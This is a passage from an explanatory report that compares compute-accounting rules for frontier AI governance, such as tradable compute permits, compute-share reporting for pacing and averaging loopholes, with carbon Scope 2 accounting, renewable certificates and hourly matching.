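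Equity share works reasonably well for emissions, because the partners' shares add up to the whole if they all use it. It would work badly for a compute threshold, which applies to each company's figure separately. If two companies owned equal shares of a model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations, each would report 6 × 10^25 and fall below a threshold of 10^26. Control suits a threshold better because the controlling company reports the full amount. But ventures that no single partner controls need a default rule, such as the Commission's practice of usually holding the coordinator responsible.

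Neither approach would work for the chain of modifications, because companies A, B and C own no part of one another and each controls only its own training. To count the full 4.8 × 10^25, a rule would have to add up all the compute that went into a set of parameters, whichever companies supplied it.

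## Offsetting, averaging and relabelling compute

The compute thresholds now in law apply to gross totals, with no offsetting credits. A developer that trains a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations can't subtract some of them because it also paid for safety research or trained nothing the year before. The European Commission lets providers leave out the compute used for safety testing, but this doesn't offset any training compute.

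Offsetting is possible when a rule uses a ratio, an average or a tradable allowance. A company can improve a ratio by enlarging the denominator, offset a high month with a low one in an average, or buy additional allowance from someone else. None of the laws described so far uses any of these, but several proposals from 2026 would.

### Tradable compute permits

Under cap-and-trade, a regulator limits total emissions, issues permits up to that limit, and lets polluters buy and sell them. The EU has run such a system since 2005. *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (Christoph, 2026) proposes a similar system for training compute. A regulator would use compute thresholds and other signs of capability to identify high-stakes training runs, then cap the compute available for those runs in a given period. Developers would need permits for the compute they use. Independent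 evaluations of a developer's safeguards would set a multiplier that raises or lowers the number of permits the developer needs. The regulator would enforce the system with random audits and escalating penalties.

The multiplier works as a discount for safety. Suppose two developers each train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. One has a multiplier of 0.5 and needs permits for 10^26 operations, while the other has a multiplier of 1.5 and needs permits for 3 × 10^26. Because the cap limits weighted compute, the actual total can exceed it. If the average multiplier were 0.8, permits for 10^27 operations would cover 1.25 × 10^27.

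Trading also suits carbon better than compute. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm whichever factory releases it, but 10^26 operations spent on one model should produce a more capable system than the same number spread over ten. If ten developers sold their permits to an eleventh, total compute would stay the same but the strongest model would become stronger. Christoph concedes that compute is not the same as harm, and sees permits as one layer alongside evaluations and incident reporting.

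With permits, even developers far from a threshold would have a reason to care about accounting conventions, because every operation they left out would save them money. Christoph acknowledges that developers could also avoid needing permits by splitting a run into pieces too small to count as high-stakes.

Carbon market regulators also issued too many permits at first, and some markets accepted questionable offsets, which are credits for cutting emissions somewhere else. Christoph's outline has no offsets for compute, which is good because the nearest equivalent would be a credit for training that a developer says it decided not to do, and nobody could check that.

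In *AI Cap-and-Trade*, Bornstein and Bedi (2026) propose tradable allowances counted in FLOP, but their aim is to reward efficiency. They want to reward it because computing's cost has marginalized academics and smaller companies and its energy use harms the environment. Their cap would apply to running models, so it would not affect training thresholds.

### Reporting compute shares

Interest in ratios comes from a debate over "pacing", which means deliberately delaying when AI reaches a given level of capability. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support work on tools for pacing. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, interprets pacing as moving compute and staff from the riskiest automated research toward customers, new applications or safety work. It does not settle which research activities should be paced.

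A compute share is the fraction of a company's total compute used for one kind of work. Anthropic's September 2026 post *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of how the company divides its compute. Wheatley (2026) reported in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that Anthropic called compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research.

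In November, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) set out how companies could report such shares regularly. A company would log every computing job in a database, with the chip-hours it used, the type of chip, who ran it, and the data or model involved. For research jobs, the log would also link to any other jobs or AI agents they started. The company would then convert the chip-hours into a common unit, use AI classifiers and people to sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else, and estimate how much of its hardware stood idle.

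Every two weeks, the company would publish its shares. The report would also give the method, the conversion ratios, an estimated error rate, and descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects from outside capabilities research. An outside auditor would verify it. Dean and Larsen illustrate the result with a company that puts most of its compute into capabilities research:

| Use of compute | Share |
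|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Idle | 7% |
| Safeguard classifiers, which check for misuse | 4% |
| Research with minimal effect on capabilities | 4% |
| Serving customers where the results feed back into training | 2% |

The report counts chip-hours, so a chip that runs for an hour at 35% of its peak speed counts the same as one that runs for an hour at 50%. The choice of utilization rate, which can decide whether a model crosses a threshold, does not affect the report.

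Companies use several kinds of chip, however, and the conversion rate between them can change the result. Dean and Larsen suggest expressing all compute in "H100-equivalents", the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would do the same work. Suppose a company does capabilities research on 100,000 new chips and serves customers on 100,000 H100s. If each new chip counts as two H100s, capabilities research makes up 67% of the company's compute. If each counts as three, the share is 75%.

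A company could honestly count a new chip as either two or three H100s, because the chip might do arithmetic three times as fast as an H100 but move data to and from memory only twice as fast, and different jobs depend on different speeds. The ratio works much like the emissions rate in a Scope 2 calculation. If companies publish their ratios, outsiders can redo the calculation, but a single set of ratios for all companies would be better because it would also make their reports comparable.

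### What to divide by

Dean and Larsen's example includes idle machines in the total. If the company left them out, it would divide 64 by 93 instead of 100, and its capabilities share would rise to 69% without any change in its research. The share also depends on how the company classifies the 2% of compute that serves customers but also feeds training. With idle machines included, counting that 2% as capabilities research would raise the share from 64% to 66%.

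| Compute in the denominator | Capabilities research alone | Including customer use that feeds training |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, including idle machines | 64% | 66% |
| Everything in use | 69% | 71% |
| Research and development only | 94% | 94% |

The last row matters for reading figures that companies already publish. Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of its AI research and development compute between July 13 and 20, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). In Dean and Larsen's example, research with minimal effect on capabilities takes 4% of all compute, which is about 6% of research compute. A reader who compared Anthropic's 6% with the example's 4% would wrongly conclude that Anthropic's share was larger.

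The denominator matters most when a rule caps a share. In the blog version of their proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", the very rapid progress they expect from automated AI research, by a year, though they are not very confident in any single detail. They also show how the company's report might look after it slowed down, with 20% of its compute going to capabilities and 7% still idle. Under a 20% cap, the company would just comply if idle machines counted toward total compute, but its share would be about 21.5%, over the cap, if they didn't.

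A company slightly over a cap could therefore comply by adding machines it doesn't use. If it uses 22 of every 100 units of compute for capabilities research, adding 10 idle units per 100 would lower that share to 20%. Few companies would buy chips just to leave them off, but Dean and Larsen's definition of idle compute includes new racks that have not started work. A company that receives a large cluster could report a lower share for several weeks without changing its research.

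Minimum shares reverse the incentive. *How to pace the US frontier*, published by the AI Futures Project in August 2026, suggested that companies use at least 70% of their compute to serve customers and at least 25% for published safety research. Idle machines would hurt a company under that rule, because they enlarge the total without counting toward either minimum. Only 5% of compute would remain for everything else, so a company with 7% idle would break the rule even if it did no capabilities research. A rule of this kind would have to exclude idle machines from the total.

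A company could also enlarge the denominator by including chips that it owns but rents to others. If the company in the example owned a second cluster of the same size and rented all of it out, dividing by everything it owned would halve its capabilities share to 32%. Dean and Larsen avoid this by counting the compute a company uses. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes outside estimates of the compute used by five large developers, some of which rent most of their chips from others. Those estimates could give a rough check on a reported total.

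Even when the share is well defined, capping it does not limit the amount of research. If a company keeps its capabilities share at 20% while its total compute doubles, it does twice as much capabilities research. A company could also lower its share without cutting any research, by adding compute to serve customers. In Dean and Larsen's first example, doubling the compute that serves customers, from 19 units to 38, would lower the capabilities share from 64% to 54%. To keep the amount of research from growing, a regulator would have to lower the cap as fast as the company's compute grows.

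### Averaging over time

Suppose a rule caps capabilities research at 20% of compute, averaged over each quarter. A company could do none for two months, spend 60% of its compute on it in the third, and still comply because the average is 20%. Under Dean and Larsen's two-week schedule, at least one report would fall entirely within the third month and show 60%.

Over the quarter, the company has done as much capabilities research as one that stayed at 20% throughout, so the burst may do little harm if the rule only aims to slow progress over several years. But in the third month the company can train a model with three times as much compute as a steady competitor could use. It could also schedule one heavy month at the end of a quarter and another at the start of the next, running at 60% for two months in a row while complying in both quarters.

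The result also depends on how the average is calculated. If the company's total compute doubles from 100 units to 200 in the third month, its capabilities research uses 120 of the quarter's 400 units, or 30%, but the average of the three monthly shares is still 20%. A rule should therefore divide the quarter's capabilities compute by the quarter's total compute, because averaging the percentages gives a large month no more weight than a small one.

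Two-week reporting periods leave little room for averaging. A company could still do all its capabilities research in the first three days of each period, but large training runs last weeks or months and would not fit. Annual matching of clean electricity has the same weakness over a longer period, because surplus certificates from one season can cover a shortfall in another.

Companies can also move work from one period to another. The AI Futures Project warns that, if a pause on training were coming, companies might generate training data in advance and use it later. A report covering only the pause would show no data generation.

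Timing may matter for safety research too. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its compute among capabilities research, safety research and customers. In the baseline case, moving compute from customers to safety research early lowers the probability of catastrophe from an assumed 75% to 51%. These numbers depend heavily on the model's assumptions, but the result illustrates why a yearly average could mislead, since it would give safety compute in December the same credit as in January.

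### The line between capabilities and other work

The hardest step is deciding which jobs count as capabilities research, because logs can show how many chip-hours an experiment used but can't settle how to classify it. Much research improves both safety and capabilities. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably, for example, can make it safer and more useful. A company under a cap would have a reason to call such work safety research, and its staff might sincerely agree.

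Dean and Larsen define capabilities research broadly, as any work with a positive effect on capabilities, even if it also improves safety. They admit they can't define the boundary crisply, but they think the exact line matters less as long as companies can't use the remaining compute in ways that greatly improve capabilities.

Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, take a similar approach. They would rather count harmless work as capabilities research than miss work that speeds up AI progress, and they treat activities that use little compute as negligible. They reject the simplest rule, which would count everything an AI company does, because companies would then have no compute left for improving safety, and because serving customers spreads power and information about what models can do.

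However, the broad definition would put much safety research under the same cap as ordinary capabilities research if most research mixes the two, as the AI Futures Project expected in August. In the slower version of Dean and Larsen's example, research with minimal effect on capabilities takes 11% of compute. If reviewers decided that half of it was mixed, the capabilities share would rise from 20% to 25.5%, and the company would have to cut something. It might well cut the safety work, because that earns less.

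Gan's model points to the same weakness. Among the constant-share rules Gan tested, a company loses little by committing to a share before it knows how well safety research will work, unless that research also advances capabilities.

Dean and Larsen's second safeguard is a random sample of projects, chosen in proportion to the compute each one used. If 10% of the compute outside capabilities research were misclassified, a sample of 30 would include at least one misclassified project about 96% of the time. If only 2% were misclassified, the chance would be about 45% in any one report, though it would grow over successive reports. A reader would still have to recognize the misclassification from the project's description.

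The AI Futures Project earlier proposed that companies publish the code and results of their safety research, with limited exceptions. Auditors would check that this had been done and would not need to decide what each project was for. A company that did capabilities research under the safety label would pay for all of it and share the benefits with its competitors. But researchers might avoid using the company's best code and methods, which would make their safety work less relevant to its newest models. The group therefore suggested starting with a minimum of about 5% of compute and raising it if the arrangement worked.

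A rule that divides up a company's own compute also misses work done elsewhere. Suppose two AI companies each buy access to the other's model and use it for their own research. Each would report the other's usage as serving customers rather than as capabilities research. A contractor could also generate training data on its own machines. Dean and Larsen count external compute and misclassification among the problems that worry them most, because both can happen without anyone deliberately lying. They recommend that companies state in each report that they are doing neither. The AI Futures Project goes further and proposes that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on data from customers.

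These statements are credible only if a false one has consequences. Dean and Larsen want companies to start by including the reports in the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires. They would later move the reports into financial disclosures or put them under a dedicated regulation. SB 53 does not limit how a developer divides its compute, so for now any commitment to a particular split would be voluntary. Dean and Larsen expect legal liability to lead chief executives and boards to check the figures themselves, but it would not stop a group of employees from hiding work from them.

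A deployment lag would let companies use only older models for AI research, for example those that finished training at least nine months earlier. Because the rule doesn't limit a share of compute, there would be no denominator to choose and nothing to average. An auditor would still have to decide which uses of a newer model count as AI research, though not whether to exempt safety research, which a simple lag would also cover. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), the forum users elifland and romeo judge caps about as good as lags or slightly better, and would ideally combine them.

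## How certificates lowered reported Scope 2 emissions

Compute thresholds allow no offsetting credits, but a company can cheaply lower its reported Scope 2 emissions by buying certificates. The GHG Protocol has endorsed this since 2015, when it told companies to report a market-based figure alongside the location-based one.

### Where the market-based method came from

Nobody can trace the electricity a factory takes from a shared grid to a particular power plant. Companies therefore used to rely only on the grid's average emissions rate, the total emissions of the plants supplying an area divided by the electricity they supplied.

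Certificates began as a way to enforce laws in some American states that required utilities to get a minimum share of their electricity from renewable sources. A utility proved compliance by handing in one certificate per megawatt-hour of renewable electricity. Generators also sold certificates in a voluntary market, to companies that were not covered by these laws but wanted to say they used renewable power. Brander, Gillenwater and Ascui (2018), in *Creative accounting*, argue that buyers confused the two markets. State mandates did lead to new renewable plants, which gave certificates a good reputation, but no mandate applies to the voluntary market.

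The GHG Protocol's 2015 Scope 2 Guidance requires every company to report a location-based figure, and companies in places where certificates or supply contracts exist to report a market-based figure too. Under its quality criteria, each certificate must carry the emissions rate of the electricity it represents, and no other document may carry the same claim. The certificate must be cancelled on the company's behalf. It should come from the market where the company uses electricity, and from a period as close as possible to that use. The criteria do not require the power plant to be new or to have needed the revenue from certificates, so certificates from a 1950s dam qualify as easily as those from a new wind farm.

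The Guidance also lets a company pick one of the two methods for its climate target and for the figures it gives its customers. The company reports both numbers, but it uses only the chosen one to judge whether it has met its target.

Brander and colleagues suggest why so many organizations accepted the method. Buyers got a cheap way to appear to meet targets, and sellers got extra income from electricity they were already generating. The GHG Protocol depends partly on funding from companies that trade certificates. Its working group was open to anyone, but the companies with the most money at stake probably put the most time into it. Brander and colleagues offer this explanation as a starting point for research rather than a documented history.

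### From wind farm to annual report

When a wind farm delivers a megawatt-hour to the grid, a registry credits the wind farm with one numbered electronic certificate. The wind farm can sell the certificate with the electricity or sell the two to different buyers. Traders call a certificate sold separately "unbundled". Brokers may resell a certificate several times. The last buyer cancels it in the registry, after which nobody can use it again.

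The two methods then use different formulas:

Location-based emissions = Q × G

Market-based emissions = C × E + (Q − C) × M

Q is the electricity the company used, in megawatt-hours, and G is the average emissions rate of the grid. C is the amount that certificates or contracts cover, and E is their emissions rate, which is zero for wind, solar and hydropower. M is the emissions rate of the residual mix, the electricity that no buyer has claimed. A company with several contracts adds a term for each.

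For the data center from the first section, Q × G gives location-based emissions of 40,000 tonnes. Once the data center buys 100,000 wind certificates, C equals Q, so both terms of the second formula are zero.

S&P Global's *Clean energy procurement held up in 2025 with more diversified approaches* (2026) puts the price of American voluntary certificates at slightly more than $2 per megawatt-hour in 2025. At that price, the data center would pay about $200,000 a year to remove 40,000 tonnes from its report, or $5 a tonne. European certificates, called guarantees of origin, cost about €0.20 at the end of 2025, which would lower the bill to €20,000, or €0.50 a tonne. Their price rose above €1 in early 2026, which would raise the bill to little more than €100,000.

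The company might find ways to cut its real emissions that cost less than certificates, but probably not many. Certificates also require no engineering work, no change in how the company runs its servers and no commitment beyond the current year.

### How much the reported figures fell

The best-known measurement comes from a 2022 study in *Nature Climate Change* by Anders Bjørn, then at Concordia University, and colleagues. They studied 115 companies with science-based targets, which are climate goals that an outside body has checked against the Paris Agreement. The data came from the companies' own filings with CDP, a charity that collects corporate climate data. According to Newswise's *Companies' use of renewable energy certificates masks inaction on carbon emissions*, the companies together reported a 31% cut in emissions between 2015 and 2019, but the cut was about 10% without the certificates.

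The team also projected that if companies kept using certificates at the same rate, they could report cuts of 7.2% a year while actually cutting 3.6%, which would be too slow to stay on the path to 1.5 degrees of warming. In that case, 42% of the Scope 2 cuts the companies had promised would not be real, according to *Companies’ Climate Goals in Jeopardy from Flawed Energy Credits*, a Bloomberg article republished by the GHG Management Institute.

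The 10% figure assumes that certificates cut no emissions. If a quarter of them had displaced fossil power, the real cut would have been about 15%, which is still only half of what the companies reported. The companies would still have overstated their cuts in that case, but by less.

Bjørn, Lund and Brander (2025), in *Up to half of companies would be behind on their climate targets*, later examined what would happen if the rules rejected only the weakest certificates. They applied three restrictions to 206 companies, based on how close the power plant was, how old it was, and whether the company had a long-term contract with it. Under all three, the companies' combined cut in Scope 2 emissions fell only from 21% to 17%, but the share of companies behind on their climate targets rose from 28% to 50% (from about 58 companies to about 103).

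A four-point change in the total could put so many companies behind because a target, like a compute threshold, is a cutoff. Many of the companies must have been only just on track, so losing a few certificates was enough for them to fall behind.

A small group of companies would look better under the stricter rules because they had already replaced weak certificates with ones that would pass. Most had moved toward certificates that would fail. Together, the companies in the sample more than doubled their purchases between the base year, usually 2019, and 2022, and some of the increase was in these weaker certificates.

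Conversely, when a company stops buying certificates, its market-based figure rises even if its electricity use stays the same. Microsoft's emissions from all sources rose 25% in its latest reported year, to 20.3 million tonnes. *How AI quietly rewrote Big Tech's climate promises* (Cruz, 2026) reports that Microsoft attributed the rise mainly to new data centers and to a pause in its use of unbundled certificates. The total alone doesn't show how much of the increase came from each. The location-based figure can help separate them because certificate purchases don't affect it.

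Companies also publish more than one total. Google's emissions in 2025 were 14.5 million tonnes on a measure it had introduced that year, and 18.8 million on one that follows the GHG Protocol. Both totals had grown by just over 80% since 2019, so the choice of measure affects the size of Google's reported emissions but hardly affects the trend. Certificates usually do change the trend, because companies have been buying more of them over time.

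### Who reports the missing tonnes

The data center's 40,000 tonnes still reach the atmosphere, so if the figures are to add up, somebody else has to report them.

Suppose the grid supplies a million megawatt-hours a year, half from old hydropower dams with no emissions and half from fossil plants that emit 0.8 tonnes per megawatt-hour. The grid emits 400,000 tonnes, an average of 0.4 tonnes per megawatt-hour. The data center buys certificates from the dams to cover its 100,000 megawatt-hours, and other customers use the remaining 900,000.

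| Situation | Data center reports | Other customers report | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No certificates | 40,000 | 360,000 | 400,000 |
| Certificates, and others use the grid average | 0 | 360,000 | 360,000 |
| Certificates, and others use the residual mix | 0 | 400,000 | 400,000 |

In the second row, the data center claims the hydropower through certificates, and everyone else counts it again through the grid average, which still includes the dams. The residual mix prevents this double counting by removing the claimed hydropower from the average. That leaves 400,000 tonnes over 900,000 megawatt-hours, or about 0.44 tonnes per megawatt-hour, and the reported total matches actual emissions.

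The residual mix works only if somebody calculates it and other customers use it. Where nobody has published one, the 2015 rules let companies use the grid average. The GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026) describes a proposal to make these companies use a fossil fuel rate instead, which would give them a strong reason to want a residual mix published.

Even a perfect residual mix moves the 40,000 tonnes to customers who mostly don't publish emissions reports, such as households and small businesses. Bjørn and co-authors made this objection in another 2025 paper. A complaint to the GHG Protocol quoted the paper, and Bassen (2026), who chairs the Protocol's Independent Standards Board, replied in August that the board would consider the complaint's points. The European compute rules have a similar gap when several companies modify a model in turn.

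Double claims are harder to fix across borders. In an article for the Royal Society of Canada, Bjørn and co-authors describe companies on dirty European grids that buy cheap certificates from old Norwegian hydropower plants. Such a company reports zero market-based emissions, while a Norwegian company's location-based figure still reflects the same hydropower. Each figure is correct under its own method, but adding the two counts the hydropower twice. The University of Edinburgh Business School (2025) traces part of the problem to the 2015 rules, which let certificates trade over wider areas than electricity usually does.

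Brander and colleagues point out that in many EU countries, a government can also count renewable generation toward its official target while the generator sells the certificates to companies. In the United States, a utility cannot sell a certificate it has used to meet a state mandate. The residual mix does not correct the European overlap, because a national target is not part of any company's inventory.

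The correction can also penalize a company that really cuts its emissions. Brander and colleagues imagine two identical companies. Company A buys certificates for all its electricity, which lowers its total reported emissions by 30%. Company B spends the same money on efficiency and uses 10% less electricity. Climate-minded investors compare the reports and prefer A, although only B has reduced demand for fossil power.

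If each company on the hypothetical grid started at 100,000 megawatt-hours and Company B now uses 90,000, B reports about 40,000 tonnes at the residual rate of 0.44 tonnes per megawatt-hour. That is what it would have reported at the grid average before the savings. Company A's purchase has raised B's rate enough to cancel B's improvement in the market-based figure.

### Whether certificates pay for new power plants

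If buying a certificate led to a new wind farm, much of this criticism would be less serious. A and B would both have cut emissions, and a zero in A's report would at least correspond to a real change somewhere.

Brander and colleagues expect little effect because existing plants already produce a large supply of certificates as a by-product. While demand is smaller than this supply, an extra buyer only takes a certificate that was available anyway, and the price barely covers the cost of marketing and handling it. Developers would have to build new plants only if demand exceeded the existing supply, and the price would then have to rise.

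Among 2,000 of the world's largest listed companies, 97 had used the market-based method to lower their reported emissions, by a total of 22.2 million tonnes a year. At 0.4 tonnes per megawatt-hour, that corresponds to about 55 million megawatt-hours, or 1% of the world's renewable generation in 2015. By this estimate, demand for certificates would have to grow a hundredfold to match the existing supply of renewable power, which was itself growing.

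This estimate is dated and probably too pessimistic. It covered only 97 companies, and not every renewable plant can sell its certificates freely. Demand has also grown a great deal. S&P Global counts 380 million megawatt-hours in the American voluntary market in 2025 and 860 million for European guarantees of origin. But price is a better test of scarcity than volume, because scarce certificates would be expensive. A guarantee of origin cost €0.20 at the end of 2025, which suggests that Europe still had far more certificates than buyers needed.

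The payments from certificates were also small. The Clean Energy Buyers Association, an industry body of corporate buyers, used an average certificate price of $2.74 per megawatt-hour for 2023 in its study *Corporate Demand Drives Clean Energy* (2025). That is a tenth of the roughly $27.50 it assumed for the federal wind power tax credit. Two earlier papers by Gillenwater, one of them with colleagues, concluded that voluntary certificates paid American developers too little, and too unpredictably, to change decisions about building wind farms. Mulder and Zomer reached a similar conclusion for the Netherlands in 2016. In France, nearly all the benefit went to large old hydropower plants, according to a 2023 study by Galzi quoted in the complaint to the GHG Protocol.

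*Does the purchase of voluntary renewable energy certificates lead to emission reductions?* (Langer, Brander, Lloyd and colleagues, 2024) reviews eight studies that modeled whole electricity systems and compares the results of five. In the models, when companies matched their electricity use with certificates over a whole year, emissions were not significantly lower than they would have been without certificates. Companies bought power from the cheapest renewable projects, which developers would have built anyway.

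This displacement can happen even when a company pays for a new plant. Suppose developers would have built 100 solar farms in a region without any corporate buyers, and a company then contracts to pay for 20 more. If those 20 take the best sites and lower the midday price of power, 20 of the original 100 may no longer be profitable to build. The region would then still have 100 solar farms, even though the company can point to 20 new ones. The effects were larger in the models when companies bought from new local plants and matched their use hour by hour.

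### The evidence for an effect

The main counter-evidence comes from O'Shaughnessy (2025), in *Impacts of Voluntary Renewable Energy Demand on Deployment*, a report for the US Environmental Protection Agency. O'Shaughnessy estimates that the voluntary market drove between 7% and 25% of new renewable capacity in the United States from 2014 to 2023. Over those years, it brought the industry an estimated $3 billion to $5 billion in extra revenue, and buyers signed long-term contracts with more than 70 gigawatts of capacity. O'Shaughnessy argues that money on that scale must affect what gets built in a competitive industry with thin profit margins.

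O'Shaughnessy mainly objects to the assumption, in the system models' comparison scenario, that developers would have built many of the same projects without corporate buyers. Real projects face delays with permits and grid connections, local opposition and volatile financing. Less than 10% of the off-site renewable capacity that opened in 2023 had no long-term contract, and O'Shaughnessy doubts that utilities could have replaced corporate buyers at the same speed.

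That is a fair criticism of the models, but O'Shaughnessy's own method has the opposite weakness. It assumes that revenue and contracts lead to construction and then estimates how much, so it cannot show that the effect exists. The top of the estimated range is more than three times the bottom. The report was also prepared for the EPA's Green Power Partnership, a program that encourages organizations to buy renewable power.

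Although the two sides reach different conclusions, O'Shaughnessy also accepts that a megawatt-hour of voluntary demand does not generally add a megawatt-hour of new generation. Yet the market-based formula gives every certificate a zero emission rate, whether it came from a plant that the buyer made possible or from a dam whose debts were paid off decades ago.

The evidence for long-term contracts is better than the evidence for unbundled certificates. In a virtual power purchase agreement, a company and a developer agree on a fixed price for a plant's output, and the plant sells its electricity on the open market. If the fixed price is $40 and the market pays $25, the company pays the developer the $15 difference. If the market pays $50, the developer pays the company $10. The steady income makes it easier for the developer to borrow money to build the plant. The company usually receives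 the certificates too.

The Clean Energy Buyers Association tested how much this helps by simulating the finances of 251 operating wind and solar projects in three large American power markets, using generation and prices from 2015 to 2024. Each project had debts sized so that its income averaged 1.5 times its payments, and it counted as financially distressed if its income over any two years fell short of what it owed. The simulated contracts paid out nothing on balance over their lifetimes, so any benefit came only from steadier income.

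Contracts cut the number of distressed projects by 80% in Texas and by 90% in the other two markets, Power Technology reported, while selling certificates alone cut it by 30%. The study comes from an organization with no reason to make certificates look weak. It shows how contracts protect projects from financial distress, but because it includes only projects that developers built, it can't show how many would not have been built without a corporate buyer.

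### The case for the companies

The companies in these studies could lower their reported emissions without misreporting anything. They used a method that the leading standard endorses, and the standard also requires companies to publish the location-based figure, which helped outsiders check the reported emissions. Researchers could measure the effect of certificates because companies had reported their electricity use and certificate purchases to CDP.

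Disclosure protects careful readers better than it protects customers who see only "100% renewable" in an advertisement. It also does little to stop companies from using the lower figure to measure progress toward their targets, which the Guidance allows.

Defenders of the method also say that critics misunderstand the purpose of an emissions inventory. In their view, it divides existing emissions among companies, much as guests split a restaurant bill, and does not measure what each company caused. Many respondents to the GHG Protocol's consultation argued that the market-based method needs no physical link between a power plant and its customer because it accurately reflects what companies buy.

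The argument is consistent as long as everyone else uses the residual mix. But companies report the result as a reduction, even though a company that moves 40,000 tonnes to its neighbors has only divided the same emissions differently. Brander and colleagues add that accounts of this kind reflect only the accounting arrangements themselves.

A stronger defense of the current rules is that they help finance clean energy, at least when the largest companies are buying. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and the mining company Rio Tinto signed the most long-term clean energy contracts in 2025, according to S&P Global, and data centers accounted for 29 of the 66 gigawatts that companies announced worldwide. If stricter rules made those contracts less attractive, developers could lose an important source of finance. Smaller companies have fewer options, because long contracts are complicated and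 developers usually want a buyer with a strong credit rating.

Some sellers are trying to make certificates work more like those contracts. Ever.green, an American company, sells certificates from plants that developers have not yet built, under agreements of at least five to ten years. The developer must declare in its contract that the deal improves an important financial measure, such as its rate of return, by at least 10%. *Making RECs Matter Again* (Simmons, 2026), written for a partner of Ever.green, quotes Ever.green's chief revenue officer as saying that it is much harder to connect standard certificates to new capacity. The officer has a commercial interest in this claim, but it is consistent with the price evidence.

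Brander and colleagues propose that companies calculate Scope 2 emissions with the location-based method only, and report the effect of any contract that made a new plant possible separately from this inventory. Company A would then get no credit for its certificates, and Company B's efficiency savings would count in full. The separate figure would still require an estimate of what developers would have built without the contract, and regulators would face the same difficulty with "adjusted compute" for distilled models.

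## Matching electricity by hour and place

The GHG Protocol's proposal keeps the market-based method but would accept fewer certificates. Under the 2015 rules, companies have mostly been able to use any certificate from the same year and market as their electricity use, and a market can be as large as the EU, or the United States and Canada together. Proposals for a stricter rule draw on three tests.

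### Three separate tests

Hourly matching counts clean generation only against electricity the company used in the same hour. Deliverability requires that the power could plausibly have reached the company over the grid. Additionality, which American writers often call incrementality, requires that the purchase led to clean generation that would not otherwise exist. Nobody can observe what developers would have built without a particular buyer, so most rules check the age of the plant instead.

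A purchase can pass one test and fail another. Suppose a data center in Virginia runs day and night.

| Source of the certificates | Same hour | Deliverable | New capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| New solar farm in Texas | Daytime only | No | Yes |
| Old nuclear plant nearby | Yes | Yes | No |
| New solar farm nearby | Daytime only | Yes | Yes |
| New solar farm nearby with enough batteries | Yes | Yes | Yes |

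The nuclear plant would have run anyway, so a company that buys its certificates can plausibly claim to use its electricity, but the purchase has changed nothing. The GHG Protocol's proposal includes tests for hour and place but not for new capacity. A related provision would narrow the gap a little by allocating electricity from legally required or publicly supported plants to all customers in proportion to their use. A single company could not then buy up the output of a publicly funded dam.

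To judge deliverability, the proposal divides grids into fixed regions and treats any plant in a company's region as able to serve it. The GHG Protocol's *Upcoming Scope 2 Public Consultation* acknowledges that this is a compromise, because transmission lines between two places can have spare capacity in one hour and be full in the next. To show that a plant outside its region can serve it, a company could point to electricity prices that indicate spare capacity between neighboring grids, or to a contract for physical delivery.

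A boundary of this kind would stop some large flows of certificates. According to the GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Summary* (2026), supporters pointed out that Norway exports certificates to the rest of Europe for far more electricity than its power lines could carry there. They also noted that Texas supplies a disproportionate share of the renewable power that American companies buy, although it has few grid connections to other states.

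### The hourly calculation

For each hour, the company takes the smaller of two amounts, its electricity use and the clean generation it bought. It adds these up and divides by its total use:

Hourly match = Σ min(Dₕ, Gₕ) / Σ Dₕ

Dₕ is the electricity the company used in hour h, and Gₕ is the clean generation it bought for that hour.

Suppose a site uses a constant 100 megawatts, or 2,400 megawatt-hours a day, and buys the output of a 240-megawatt solar farm that runs at full power for ten hours a day. The farm also generates 2,400 megawatt-hours, so the site's match over the day is 100%. Hourly matching counts only the 100 megawatts the site uses during each of those ten hours, so the match is 1,000 of the 2,400 megawatt-hours, or 42%.

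The other 1,400 megawatt-hours of solar power don't reduce the site's reported emissions, although the site could sell those certificates to another user of midday power. The site must also apply an emissions rate to the electricity it used during the 14 dark hours. If unclaimed electricity on its grid emits 0.5 tonnes per megawatt-hour, the site reports 700 tonnes for the day instead of zero.

| Purchase | Match over the day | Match by the hour |
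|---|---|---|
| 100 MW of solar | 42% | 42% |
| 240 MW of solar | 100% | 42% |
| 480 MW of solar | 100%, with as much again unused | 42% |
| 240 MW of solar, plus 60 MW of wind for the other 14 hours | 100%, with some unused | 77% |
| 240 MW of solar, with batteries that store the surplus and lose 15% of it | 100% | 91% |

Once the site has enough solar, it has a reason to buy wind or batteries only under the hourly calculation, because more solar without storage would not raise its hourly match. The site could also raise that match by moving some of its work to the daytime. Using 128 megawatts in the sunny hours and 80 in the others would keep its total use the same and raise the match to 53%.

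This difference in incentives is the main argument for the hourly rule, but the table also supports one of the opponents' arguments. A site that buys 100 megawatts of solar has the same hourly match as one that buys 240, so a company that cannot afford batteries might respond to the rule by buying less solar.

The hourly figure also depends on conventions. Google's version also counts the clean share of ordinary grid power in the hours that its purchases don't cover. If 30% of the power on the site's grid were clean in the dark hours, the site's match would be 59% under Google's version and 42% under the formula above.

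The GHG Protocol would also let companies without hourly meter data use a load profile, an estimate of how a monthly or annual total divides into hours. It ranks the profiles, with one for the specific facility at the top and a flat average across all hours at the bottom. For a factory that works only at night, the flat average would make solar power seem to cover 42% of its use when it covered none. For an office that uses power only while the sun shines, it would understate solar's share. The ranking matters because, if companies could choose freely, the office would install meters and the factory would not.

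### What the models find

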